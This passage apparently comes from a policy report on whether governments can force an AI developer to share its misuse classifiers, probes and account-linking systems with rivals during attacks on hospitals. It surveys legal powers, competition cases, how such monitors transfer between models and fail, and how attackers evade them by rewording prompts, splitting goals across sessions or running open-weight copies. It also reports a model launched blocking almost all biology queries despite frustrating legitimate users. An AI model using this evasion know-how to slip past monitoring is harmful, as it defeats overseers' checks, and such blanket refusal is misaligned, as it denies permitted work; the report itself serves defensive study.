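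Australia's Assistance and Access Act, also passed in 2018, reaches technology companies more easily. It covers providers of electronic services with users in Australia, which probably includes AI developers with Australian customers. Police and intelligence agencies can issue a technical assistance notice requiring a company to help in ways it already can. The attorney-general, with the communications minister's approval, can issue a technical capability notice requiring a company to build a new way to help. Law enforcement can use these powers for offences punishable by at least three years in prison, which would include breaking into hospital networks.

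A notice could make Arden run its account-linking system on its own service to look for the attackers' replacement accounts. It could also require technical information, possibly including source code. If police lawfully obtained Birch's records, they might ask Arden to analyse them, which would work like a slow form of hosted access with the police as intermediary. But the help must go to the agency for the agency's own functions, and unauthorised disclosure of information about a notice is a crime. The Act therefore provides no way to supply Birch with the tool or run it continuously on Birch's service.

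The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 has a similarly named power with a different purpose. A British technical capability notice requires a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to carry out surveillance warrants, for example by removing encryption that it applied itself. A minister issues the notice, and a judicial commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance powers, must approve it. The Act's definition of an operator covers providers of webmail and cloud storage, so it may also cover an AI developer whose users create and store messages online. A notice could help the police obtain the attackers' conversations from Arden, but carrying out a warrant does not require a misuse classifier.

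These notices can also lead a company to withdraw a service. In early 2025, the press reported that the British government had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to British customers. If a government tried to stretch such a power to cover detection tools, Arden could withdraw a product from that country.

Another power in the same Act, the national security notice, is closer to a sharing order. A minister can require a telecommunications operator in the UK to take specified steps in the interests of national security, again with a judicial commissioner's approval. Those steps may include providing services or facilities to deal with an emergency, as defined in the Civil Contingencies Act. If Arden had a sufficient presence in Britain and counted as an operator, a minister might order it to screen Birch's traffic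 during the hospital attacks. The Act doesn't mention supplying a rival or clearly forbid it. Arden would argue that Parliament meant operators to help the intelligence and emergency services, and that a lasting transfer of its secrets would need much clearer words. That argument would be weaker if the order only required temporary screening on Arden's own servers.

### A tool in Birch's hands

Under Article 29 of the EU emergency regulation, the Commission can send a company a priority-rated request to produce or supply crisis-relevant goods when there is a severe and persistent shortage that other measures can't solve. Such a request can benefit a competitor. The company can refuse without giving reasons, and the Commission must tell it that it is free to refuse. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have let it impose such orders on unwilling companies, but legislators removed that power.

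Once a company accepts, the request becomes binding and takes priority over its other contracts. The company receives a fair price that reflects what it gives up, and it isn't liable under the law of a member state for contracts it has to break to comply. This could help Arden if it wanted to cooperate but had already promised all its capacity to banks. The Commission could name Birch as a beneficiary if it could show that the choice was non-discriminatory and complied with competition law. But Article 29 covers only goods, so it would exclude hosted screening, and it's unclear whether it would cover a copy of the software. For services, the regulation lets the Commission buy on behalf of two or more member states, but this also requires a willing seller.

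Competition law applies whether or not Arden consents. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a company to abuse a dominant position, and refusing to supply a rival is occasionally an abuse. The Court of Justice developed the test in three cases. In *Magill* (1995), it upheld an order making broadcasters license their copyrighted television listings to a magazine that wanted to publish a combined weekly guide. In *Bronner* (1998), it held that a newspaper could refuse a smaller Austrian rival access to its home-delivery network, because the rival could use the post, shops and kiosks. *IMS Health* (2004) concerned a copyrighted map that divided Germany into 1,860 areas and had become the standard way to report drug sales.

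The cases produce four conditions for compelling a dominant company to license intellectual property:

1. The input is indispensable for doing business in a neighbouring market, so no realistic substitute exists and building one isn't economically viable.
2. The refusal is likely to eliminate competition in that market.
3. The refusal prevents the appearance of a new product for which there is potential demand.
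4. The company has no objective justification for refusing.

*Bronner* concerned a physical service, so it didn't require the third condition. Later rulings have also narrowed when a claimant must prove indispensability. In *Slovak Telekom* (2021), the court held that a claimant didn't have to prove it where telecoms law already obliged the company to give access to its network. *Alphabet v AGCM* (2025) concerned Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to make it work with an electric-car charging app. The court held that a refusal can be abusive even if access isn't indispensable, provided the company designed its platform for others to use. The company may still refuse if access would compromise the platform's security or is technically impossible.

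Birch would probably lose under these tests. It would first have to prove that Arden was dominant in a relevant market, which is difficult when several developers offer competing models and most build their own detectors. Birch is also still in business without Arden's classifier, which suggests that the classifier isn't indispensable. Deaths or injuries among hospital patients wouldn't change that, because the tests protect competition. Arden built the classifier for its own use, so the strict test would apply. If Arden already sold screening to banks, Birch could argue that the Android Auto ruling applied instead, but Arden could reply that giving more companies access would endanger the tool's secrecy.

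The Microsoft case shows what a successful claim can compel a company to disclose. In September 1998, Sun Microsystems asked Microsoft for the information it needed to make its server software work properly with Windows. Microsoft refused, and Sun complained to the Commission that December. In March 2004, the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million, partly for a separate abuse involving its media player. It also gave Microsoft 120 days to disclose complete and accurate specifications of the protocols that Windows computers and servers used to communicate. Rivals could use these to write their own compatible software, but would not receive Microsoft's source code.

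Microsoft argued that the protocols were valuable trade secrets. The EU's Court of First Instance assumed that they deserved the same protection as intellectual property and still upheld the order in September 2007. It also relaxed two of the conditions. The Commission had to show only a risk to effective competition, not the disappearance of every competitor. It also did not have to identify a particular new product that the refusal had prevented, as long as the refusal held back technical development.

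Price caused much of the delay. Microsoft first asked for 2.98% of a licensee's product revenue for the secret information and 3.87% for a patent licence. In October 2007 it agreed to a single payment of €10,000 for the information and an optional patent licence at 0.4%. For a rival with €50 million in annual product revenue, the cost of the information fell from €1.49 million a year to €10,000 in total. The Commission fined Microsoft another €280.5 million in 2006 for incomplete documentation and €899 million in 2008 for its earlier prices. The court reduced the 2008 fine to €860 million in 2012.

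Almost nine years passed between Sun's complaint and the final terms, including more than three and a half years after the Commission's order. Some of that delay wouldn't recur with Arden, because its labelled examples already exist as files, whereas Microsoft had to write usable documentation for a complicated system. But the Commission would still have to define the market, prove dominance and hear Arden's defence, and that work took more than five years in the Microsoft case.

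The Commission can impose interim measures in urgent competition cases, but these have not been a quick way to obtain secrets either. NDC Health, a competitor of IMS Health, complained about access to the German sales map in December 2000, and the Commission ordered IMS to license it in July 2001. A court suspended the order the following month, and the Commission later withdrew it. In 2019, the Commission imposed interim measures on the chipmaker Broadcom less than four months after opening its formal investigation, but that order suspended contract terms and did not require Broadcom to disclose any secrets. Four months might be fast enough for a prolonged campaign like the telephone fraud, but interim measures require a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition, so the victims' losses alone would not justify them.

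## Whether a detection tool works on another developer's system

Even if Arden complies with a lawful order to share its tool, Birch and Cole gain nothing unless the tool also works on their models and with their customers. No known study has tested one AI company's private classifier on another company's live service. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) noted that there was no public evaluation of the main companies' in-house monitoring systems. The evidence therefore comes from open tools, small research models and developers' accounts of using a classifier on more than one of their own models.

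### Signature lists and text classifiers

A signature list is easy to transfer between developers because it doesn't depend on any model. As long as Birch computes its hashes with the same formula as Arden, a match means the same thing on both services.

The list's value depends on how often attackers repeat themselves. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) gives a rough measure, based on two detectors run over 1.5 million user messages from a site where people compare chatbots. Of the flagged messages, 37.4% exactly repeated an earlier one. The 6,403 messages flagged as attempts to override a model's safety rules contained only 2,199 different texts, so a list of everything already seen would have caught about two-thirds of them. These messages all came from one site, and some of the flags were mistakes. The hospital attackers might repeat themselves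 more at first, because they would bring the same files and scripts to Birch.

A text classifier can read any model's conversations. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) used Llama Guard 3, Meta's open safety classifier, to label answers from several companies' models. Anthropic has used classifiers built on its small Haiku model to guard both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* judged that changing the guarded model made little difference to the results.

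New users and attacks weaken a detection tool more than a new model does. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten open classifiers on 1,300 published prompts and 145 newly written ones. The most consistent classifier lost 6.5 percentage points of accuracy on the new prompts, while Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the highest overall accuracy, lost 57.2. In *GuardNet* (2026), one widely used detector scored perfectly on a test that overlapped with public data but identified none of the attacks in a set that was new to it. Arden's classifier would have an initial advantage because it was trained on the same group's attacks, but that advantage would shrink if the group changed its methods.

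The share of conversations a classifier refuses at a given threshold also depends on the traffic. Anthropic set two versions of its classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. On Claude's own traffic, those versions refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Both rates were below the target, but the rate on Birch's traffic might be above it, especially if many of its customers are security firms. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, SecurityBrief quoted a practitioner who said that Anthropic had reported a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, but that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards significantly more often in the practitioner's own tests.

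Some of these disagreements are about what counts as misuse. In the study of 1.5 million messages, a word list and a harassment classifier agreed weakly, scoring 0.122 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The word list caught attempts to override safety rules, which the classifier missed because they contained nothing abusive. Birch would inherit Arden's view of what to look for and might want to rewrite the policy behind the tool. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* points out that changing the policy behind a conventional classifier usually means retraining it.

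### Detectors that read activations

Arden's probe can't be used directly on Birch's model. According to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), two models' internal states have different dimensions and bases, so matching the dimensions isn't enough to make the probe work.

Bakker and Louizos tested whether probes transfer between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two open models with the same width and depth. Ordinary probes trained on one model did no better than chance on the other.

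They also tried a way round the problem. Instead of giving the probe the raw activations h(x) for a conversation x, they gave it the angles between h(x) and the activations for a fixed set of example conversations, called anchors:

r(x) = [ angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(aₖ)) ]

Both models process the same k anchors, so a conversation's list of angles to those anchors has the same length and order in each. If conversations resemble the same anchors in both models, a probe trained on one model's angles can be used on the other without retraining.

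The results varied widely. Bakker and Louizos measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. On one set of safety prompts, AUROC fell from 94.9% on the probe's own model to 86.4% when the probe was transferred within a group of six small models. It fell to 57.5% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a model outside that group, though this estimate is noisy because the newer models gave few unsafe answers. On prompts from real chatbot users, AUROC on three models outside the group ranged from 66.9% to 87.6%. Losses were larger when the researchers allowed only 10% false alarms, and a live service usually has to keep false alarms far below that.

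Other research is more encouraging. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trains a translator between each model's activations and a shared format. Probes built on the shared format had an AUROC of 0.966 on the original models and, without retraining, 0.959 on a model added later. But *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found that probes transferred between two small, related models did poorly on code and language data until the researchers retrained them. Much of what Arden's tool has to judge is code. No known study has transferred a probe between two companies' frontier models. To use a translator, Birch would have to run a shared set of texts through its model and record the activations.

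A probe can stop working even on the model it was built for if that model is updated. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models and then updated the models. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run did little damage. After ordinary fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), performance dropped by at least five points in 43% of the tests, and almost 14% of the probes became unusable. In a smaller follow-up test, Duan repaired every failure by realigning the activations, without new labelled examples. An order for a probe would therefore need to cover maintenance too, or the probe might fail at Birch's next model update.

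If Birch instead trained its own probe on Arden's labelled examples, it might not need all of them. Anthropic trained its probe on about a quarter of its dataset and found that using more of it didn't help.

If Arden shared only its text-scoring stage, Birch would lack the probe, which screens traffic using little compute and also contributes to the final score. In Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe contributes 55% of the final score for suspicious exchanges. It also sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so without it the text classifier would read about 18 times as much. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes a similar two-stage design for Fable 5's cyber safeguards. In earlier research, Anthropic found that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a separate safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of running the model.

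Hosted access would avoid the mismatch, but a probe trained on the answers Arden's model writes might be less accurate when that model is only reading another model's answers. A probe that checks only prompts, like the ones Kramár and colleagues studied, should lose less accuracy.

### Account-level systems

Systems that link accounts depend less on the model than on the records a company keeps. Arden's system compares network addresses, payment details and past conversations. If Birch stores none of these, the system can't link Birch's accounts.

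*Magnet* (2026) found that checks on single sessions fail when a user spreads a harmful goal over many sessions that each look harmless. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for attacks that are also divided among several accounts. It scores each request, groups it with similar earlier requests from all users, and has a language model examine a group once it contains enough suspicious material. An ordinary monitor caught these attacks only about 20% of the time at modest false-positive rates. The new monitor caught them about 30% earlier and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

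The method should work with any model, because it compares the text of requests. But it must store suspicious requests from many users, and some developers promise business customers that they won't keep such data. Developers can change these policies. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes a 30-day retention period that Anthropic introduced partly to catch abuse spread over many requests. If Birch adopted the same policy on the day of an order, it would still need 30 days to build up the full history.

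Scale is another problem. Brown and colleagues mixed in up to 100 harmless conversations for every malicious one, and the monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. A large service might have 100,000 harmless conversations for each malicious one.

### Published performance

The table gives published results for several leading systems, but the tests differ too much to rank the systems. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of harmful examples a tool catches with the share of its alerts that are correct.

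| System | Design | Detection | False alarms | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, previous generation | Separate text classifiers for prompts and outputs | 18.7 serious weaknesses per million attack queries | Refused 0.073% of live traffic | The baseline for the next two rows |
| Anthropic, two text stages | Small classifier, then a larger one | 8.8 per million | 0.036% | 27.8% of baseline |
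| Anthropic, current generation | Probe, then a probe and text classifier together | 5.1 per million | 0.05% | 3.5% of baseline |
| Google, probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe, with a language model for uncertain cases | Lower overall error than Flash alone | Counted in the overall error | About 1/50 of Flash alone |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Open model that applies any written policy | F1 of 79.9 on ToxicChat | Counted in F1 | Runs on a 16 GB graphics card, but slowly at scale |
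| Llama Guard 3 | Open trained text classifier | F1 of 87.8 | Counted in F1 | A separate 8-billion-parameter model |

The version of Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic released in 2025 raised refusals by 0.38% and computing costs by 23.7%, according to Anthropic. Paid testers found only one serious weakness in the current system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Anthropic counts a weakness as serious if it yields detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This result measures how hard the system is to break and can't be converted into a percentage of attackers caught. In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against the probe alone.

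The two-stage text system is the best available guide to how Arden's tool would perform for Birch without the probe. It worked well, but it cost eight times as much to run as the current system, and expert testers outside Anthropic's bounty programme eventually found general ways round it. Google's probes have limits too. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques didn't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

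The open tools are easier to compare because outsiders can run them. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) ranks Llama Guard 3 best of four open classifiers on two public benchmarks. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a harder test, in which the model had to apply several policies at once and get every label right. The larger model succeeded 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, against 52.2% for OpenAI's private system. OpenAI warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform these models. It added no cybersecurity data when training them, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would handle the hospital attacks.

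### False alarms and the staff to review them

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose Birch handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. Arden's classifier catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

- correct alerts: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- false alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- share of alerts that are correct: 90 / 10,090 ≈ 0.9%

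More than 99% of the alerts are therefore wrong. This usually doesn't show up in benchmarks because they contain a much higher share of harmful examples than real traffic does. The same detector would have an F1 of about 95 on a test set that was half malicious, but below 2 on Birch's traffic.

If a reviewer needs five minutes per alert and can review for six hours a day, Birch would need about 140 reviewers on duty each day. Suppose a second automated stage keeps 95% of the correct alerts and only 2% of the false ones. Reviewers would then see about 86 malicious conversations and 200 innocent ones a day, so 30% of the alerts would be correct. Birch would need four reviewers at five minutes per alert, or 24 if each took half an hour, which is plausible when a reviewer has to distinguish a hired security tester from a criminal.

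The second stage must make different mistakes from the first. If it kept 20% of the first stage's false alarms, reviewers would see nearly 2,100 alerts, and Birch would need about 29 reviewers even if each alert took five minutes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that the errors of a probe and a text classifier are more independent than those of two text classifiers. A tool that reached Birch without its probe might therefore need more reviewers as well as more computing power.

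Birch wouldn't need a person to check every alert if its response to alerts were mild. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that requests flagged on Fable 5 would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. If Birch did the same with Arden's classifier, about 10,000 innocent customers a day might get a weaker answer, which Birch could probably defend during an attack on hospitals. Banning those customers would be much harder to defend, so Birch would still need reviewers before closing accounts or calling the police. The reviewers might not have to find each malicious conversation, because one confirmed case could lead them to the group's other accounts.

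### Installation time and the length of an incident

No developer is known to have published how long it took to install another company's misuse classifier. The times in the table are estimates based on the work involved, and they assume that Birch has capable engineers and Arden cooperates.

| Tool | Main work for Birch | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Signature list | Match the hash format and connect the lookup | Hours to a few days |
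| Text classifier | Run the model, test it on live traffic, set thresholds and train reviewers | One to four weeks |
| Probe rebuilt from Arden's data | Record activations, train the probe and test it | Two to six weeks |
| Account-linking system | Adapt it to Birch's records and collect history | One to three months |

Developers take weeks to prepare even their own detection tools. Anthropic tested its current classifiers for a month in shadow mode, scoring live traffic without blocking anything. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers assigned to its safeguards in the month before the model's launch by moving staff from other teams. When the model returned, a new classifier still flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

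Birch could measure the tool's false-positive rate quickly. At its volume, 100,000 conversations arrive in about 15 minutes, and a 0.1% rate would produce about 100 false alarms among them. One reviewer could read those in a day or two, and the estimate would be accurate to within about 20%. Birch would want to spread the sample over a week, because weekend users may differ from weekday users.

Birch couldn't measure missed attacks this way, since a random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain only about one that was malicious. To learn whether the tool still caught 90% of attacks, Birch would need recorded attacks from Arden or from its own investigations. It would also need those cases to train reviewers to recognize this group's activity and to know when to ask for help.

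If Birch were in a hurry, it could accept more false alarms. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless and low-risk requests that a classifier blocks as a precaution, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. In cybersecurity, the problem eased only gradually. Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but Anthropic said Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. Birch could likewise start with a low threshold and raise it as reviewers learned which alerts were wrong.

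Birch could start using a written policy sooner than a trained classifier. It could give Arden's policy to gpt-oss-safeguard within a day, as a stopgap while its engineers installed the full tool. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for developers who lack enough examples to train a classifier and can tolerate slower answers.

Except perhaps for signatures, none of these tools could have been ready within the 13 hours that OpenAI's agents needed at Hugging Face. A text classifier might be ready near the end of a three-week campaign like the one that used a stolen AI access key. Even an account-linking system would have months to work against the year-long telephone fraud. In the earlier estimate of harm prevented, a slow installation reduces H, the harm still to come, and a poor fit reduces g, the improvement in detection. An order that looks worthwhile based on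 Arden's detection figures could therefore achieve very little based on Birch's.

### Copies of open-weight models

Suppose Cole publishes its model's weights as well as running a service. Arden's classifier could protect the service, because every request passes through Cole's servers and Cole can refuse to answer it. It couldn't protect copies people have already downloaded, because those run on users' own computers, where Cole can't see the prompts or answers and has no account to close.

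Cole could package the classifier with its next release, but anyone who controls the computer can run the model without it. OpenAI faced a mild version of this problem with gpt-oss-safeguard, which it doesn't recommend using as a chatbot. OpenAI tested the model's safety in that role anyway, because anyone can use an open model that way. Cole could also train its next model to refuse more requests, but that wouldn't change the copies people already have.

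An order could still cover companies that host Cole's model for paying customers, since their servers handle the conversations. Giving the tool to these companies would be more useful than giving it to Cole. They could stop attackers who lack the hardware or skill to run a large model themselves, and much of the model's use may be through hosting companies.

The hospital attackers' next step would then depend on how well they could manage with a private copy of an open-weight model. The earlier example assumed that the tool stopped six attacks and that the group then completed three of them with such a model. The order would protect all six hospitals if the group needed abilities that only hosted models offered, but it would protect none if the open-weight model were good enough for all six attacks, however well Arden's classifier worked at Birch and Cole.

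## Necessity and the alternatives to compulsion

Even with a lawful power and a tool that works on Birch's system, a government could lose in court if it could have protected the hospitals in a way that intruded less on Arden. European judges would consider this, but American judges do so only in some kinds of cases.

### The test in Europe and the United States

EU courts, and British courts in human rights cases, use a proportionality test with four steps:

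1. The measure must have a legitimate aim. Protecting patients qualifies, but helping Birch keep its customers would not.
2. It must be suitable, which means capable of contributing to that aim. An order for a probe that can't read Birch's model would fail here.
3. It must be necessary, which means that no less intrusive measure would work as well.
4. It must be proportionate in the strict sense, so the harm to Arden's rights must not outweigh the good the measure achieves. An order to publish Arden's training data would probably fail if it could prevent only one minor break-in.

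Most of the argument in Arden's case would be about necessity. An order can still be necessary when a gentler measure exists, if that measure is much weaker or slower. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the UK Supreme Court asked whether a less intrusive measure could have been used without unacceptably compromising the objective. Germany's Constitutional Court also doesn't count an alternative as milder if it puts a heavier burden on third parties or the public.

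*Bank Mellat* also shows the danger of singling out one company. The Treasury had barred British financial firms from dealing with an Iranian bank that it linked to Iran's nuclear programme. The court quashed the ban, partly because the Treasury couldn't justify targeting one bank when Iranian banks generally posed the same risk, and partly because it hadn't let the bank comment first. A minister who chose Arden would need to explain why another developer's detector wouldn't do, and should let Arden comment before signing.

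American constitutional law has no general necessity test. A judge would first ask whether Congress had authorized the order. How closely the judge then reviewed it would depend on the right at stake. For ordinary economic regulation, the government needs only a rational reason. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld a rule about opticians while accepting that it might often be needless and wasteful. If an order restricted speech because of its content, the government would usually have to show that it had chosen the least restrictive means. If an order took property, the government would owe compensation but wouldn't have to prove that no milder measure was available.

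A federal court can also set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency ignored an obvious alternative. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), regulators had scrapped a rule on automatic seatbelts and airbags without considering a rule for airbags alone, and the Supreme Court made them reconsider. This doctrine would apply to the Commerce Department but not directly to the President. Arden could therefore win in Europe by showing that a milder measure would have worked, while in the United States it would more often have to show that officials had not considered one.

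### Questions for an official

Five questions would help an official decide whether an order is necessary:

1. What exactly does the recipient lack? It may need the attackers' account details, a trained classifier or only more reviewers.
2. Does a substitute exist, either on the market or in the recipient's own hands?
3. Has anyone asked the source developer, and for what? A company that refuses to hand over a copy hasn't refused to sell hosted access.
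4. How long can talks last before people come to harm?
5. What is the mildest form of sharing that would be enough?

The fourth question has an arithmetical answer when investigators can predict the date of an attack. The latest day on which talks can end is

d = T − o − i

where T is the number of days until the attack, o is the time needed to issue an order and i is the time needed to install the tool. If the group plans to hit a hospital chain in 30 days, an order takes 3 days and installation takes 14, the talks must end by day 13.

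A continuing campaign has no single deadline, so the official has to weigh the harm that each day of talks would allow. In the earlier example, the order protected 3 of the 15 hospitals that the group would attack after installation. If the group attacks one hospital every three days, the order protects one hospital about every 15 days, and a week's delay leaves roughly half a hospital unprotected on average. The government could reduce even that loss by drafting the order, and having Birch start its integration work, during the talks.

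### Exchanging information

AI developers share safety and security information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that the agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats such as attackers and their methods, and dangerous capabilities. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, including improving systems that detect misuse.

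Two older schemes deal with other kinds of abuse. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017 to share hashes of terrorist images and videos. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse, announced Lantern in November 2023. Lantern's members share usernames, email addresses, keywords and other signals about suspected offenders.

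| Scheme | Members | Published volume | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six | None | Safety improvements at member firms, without figures |
| GIFCT | More than 30 | Roughly two million hashes | Spread hashes for over 800 versions of the Christchurch attack video |
| Lantern | 26 at the end of 2024 | About one million signals | Action against about 100,000 accounts in 2024 |

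Lantern is the closest model for what Birch needs first, because its signals can lead one company to accounts that another company has already caught. During its pilot, the storage company Mega shared web addresses that it had removed, and Meta used them to find and remove more than 10,000 profiles, pages and accounts. But a Lantern member has to investigate each lead with its own tools and staff. Lantern also took about two years to develop, so developers couldn't build an equivalent after an attack had begun.

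GIFCT's experience shows that people can evade a shared list. After a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, users kept editing the video to avoid matching, so the companies needed hashes for hundreds of versions. The hospital attackers could reword their prompts even more easily.

The Frontier Model Forum has gone a little further than passing on facts. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and have used shared information to build datasets for evaluating models. The Forum also plans to share tools that are too sensitive to publish, and to try exchanges with developers outside its membership. Those plans would matter a great deal to a small developer. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing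 Agreement*, the agreement was restricted to member firms when it was announced, so if Birch is not one of the six, it may have no right to anything that Arden sends through the Forum. The Forum has not published how much its members share, so outsiders cannot tell whether they exchange useful material every week or only occasionally.

### The legal protection for voluntary exchange

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes several legal reasons not to share information. It lets companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" for cybersecurity purposes despite other laws. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists protections that include an exemption from antitrust liability for exchanges between private companies, immunity from lawsuits over monitoring one's own systems, and exemption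 from public-records laws. Companies that share with the government also keep their trade secret protection and legal privilege.

The Act defines a defensive measure to include a device, procedure, signature or technique that detects a known or suspected threat. Arden's classifier probably qualifies, although no court is known to have ruled on the question. If it does qualify, Arden could already give it to Birch under federal protection, and fear of antitrust law would be a weak reason to refuse.

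The protection applies only to cybersecurity, so it would cover the hospital break-ins but probably not a classifier for weapons chemistry or the telephone fraud. Before sharing an indicator, companies must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to a threat. Birch would therefore take a risk by sending Arden all its customers' conversations for screening, since nearly all of those conversations are innocent. Sharing is also voluntary under the Act, which doesn't let federal agencies require a company to give information to anyone.

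The Act's expiry dates have also become a problem. It lapsed on October 1, 2025, and Congress revived it that November until January 30, 2026. After another short lapse, Congress renewed it retroactively until September 30, as Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains. A stopgap spending law in September extended it to December 11, 2026, according to Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026). Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, as an obstacle to a longer renewal because he wants changes to protect free speech.

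The House has voted to extend the Act through 2035 as part of the annual defense policy bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations urged congressional leaders on November 1 to keep the extension, but the Senate had not begun debating its own bill after a procedural vote failed in July. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain.

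If the Act lapses again, information that companies shared before the lapse will stay protected, but new exchanges will not be covered. A list of indicators that Arden sent on December 10 would still be protected, but a hosted service that Birch used every day would lose its protection in the middle of the incident.

### What the White House has asked for

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 concerns access to models more than detection tools. It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). It also directs the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, as A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* explains. The clearinghouse,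 called Gold Eagle, brings companies and agencies together to find and patch software flaws. It might help hospitals fix the flaws that the attackers use, but it wouldn't help Birch recognise the attackers. Industry associations say that Gold Eagle itself depends on the protections of the 2015 Act.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework for model access in early August but did not publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the President in September to release it. Until he does, nobody outside the process can know whether it includes a commitment to share safety tools.

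On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary, and press accounts mention no promise to share detection tools with competitors.

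### Getting a tool without an order

Birch could start with free software. ROOST, a nonprofit launched in February 2025 with backing from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, develops open safety tools and raised more than $27 million for its first years. One of its tools, Osprey, came from Discord and lets investigators write rules for finding abusive accounts. Osprey could save Birch weeks of engineering, but it would not include rules for this particular group. Open tools lack the recent, private knowledge of an attack that makes Arden's tool valuable.

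A government could also buy the service. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has done something similar since 2017 with Protective DNS, which stops computers from connecting to known malicious websites. The company Nominet built it, and public bodies could use it without charge. A ministry could likewise pay Arden to screen for Birch and Cole. No government is known to have bought one AI developer's classifier for another's use. Arden would also have the bargaining power of a sole seller. But a purchase is milder than an order, even at a high price, because Arden could refuse to sell.

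Developers that want to cooperate but worry about antitrust law could use section 708 of the US Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act within an agreement developed with officials. The President must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programs. The attorney general must also find that a less anti-competitive arrangement couldn't reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. The defence could protect cooperation that falls outside the 2015 Act, for example on biological weapons threats.

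Section 708 is slow for an emergency power. FEMA held a public meeting in May 2020 on a Covid-19 agreement with makers and distributors of medical supplies, and the agreement took effect that August. Meetings are also open by default, though officials can close them to protect sensitive information. Section 708 would suit a standing arrangement better than one that Arden, Birch and Cole had to negotiate during an attack.

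American electricity companies agreed in advance to help one another through the Spare Transformer Equipment Program, which dates from 2006. They keep spare transformers, and their contracts require them to sell these to one another if a terrorist attack destroys a substation and the President declares an emergency. Because a transformer works only at the right voltage, the program groups equipment by class. A similar contract between AI developers would have to specify which models a tool could protect.

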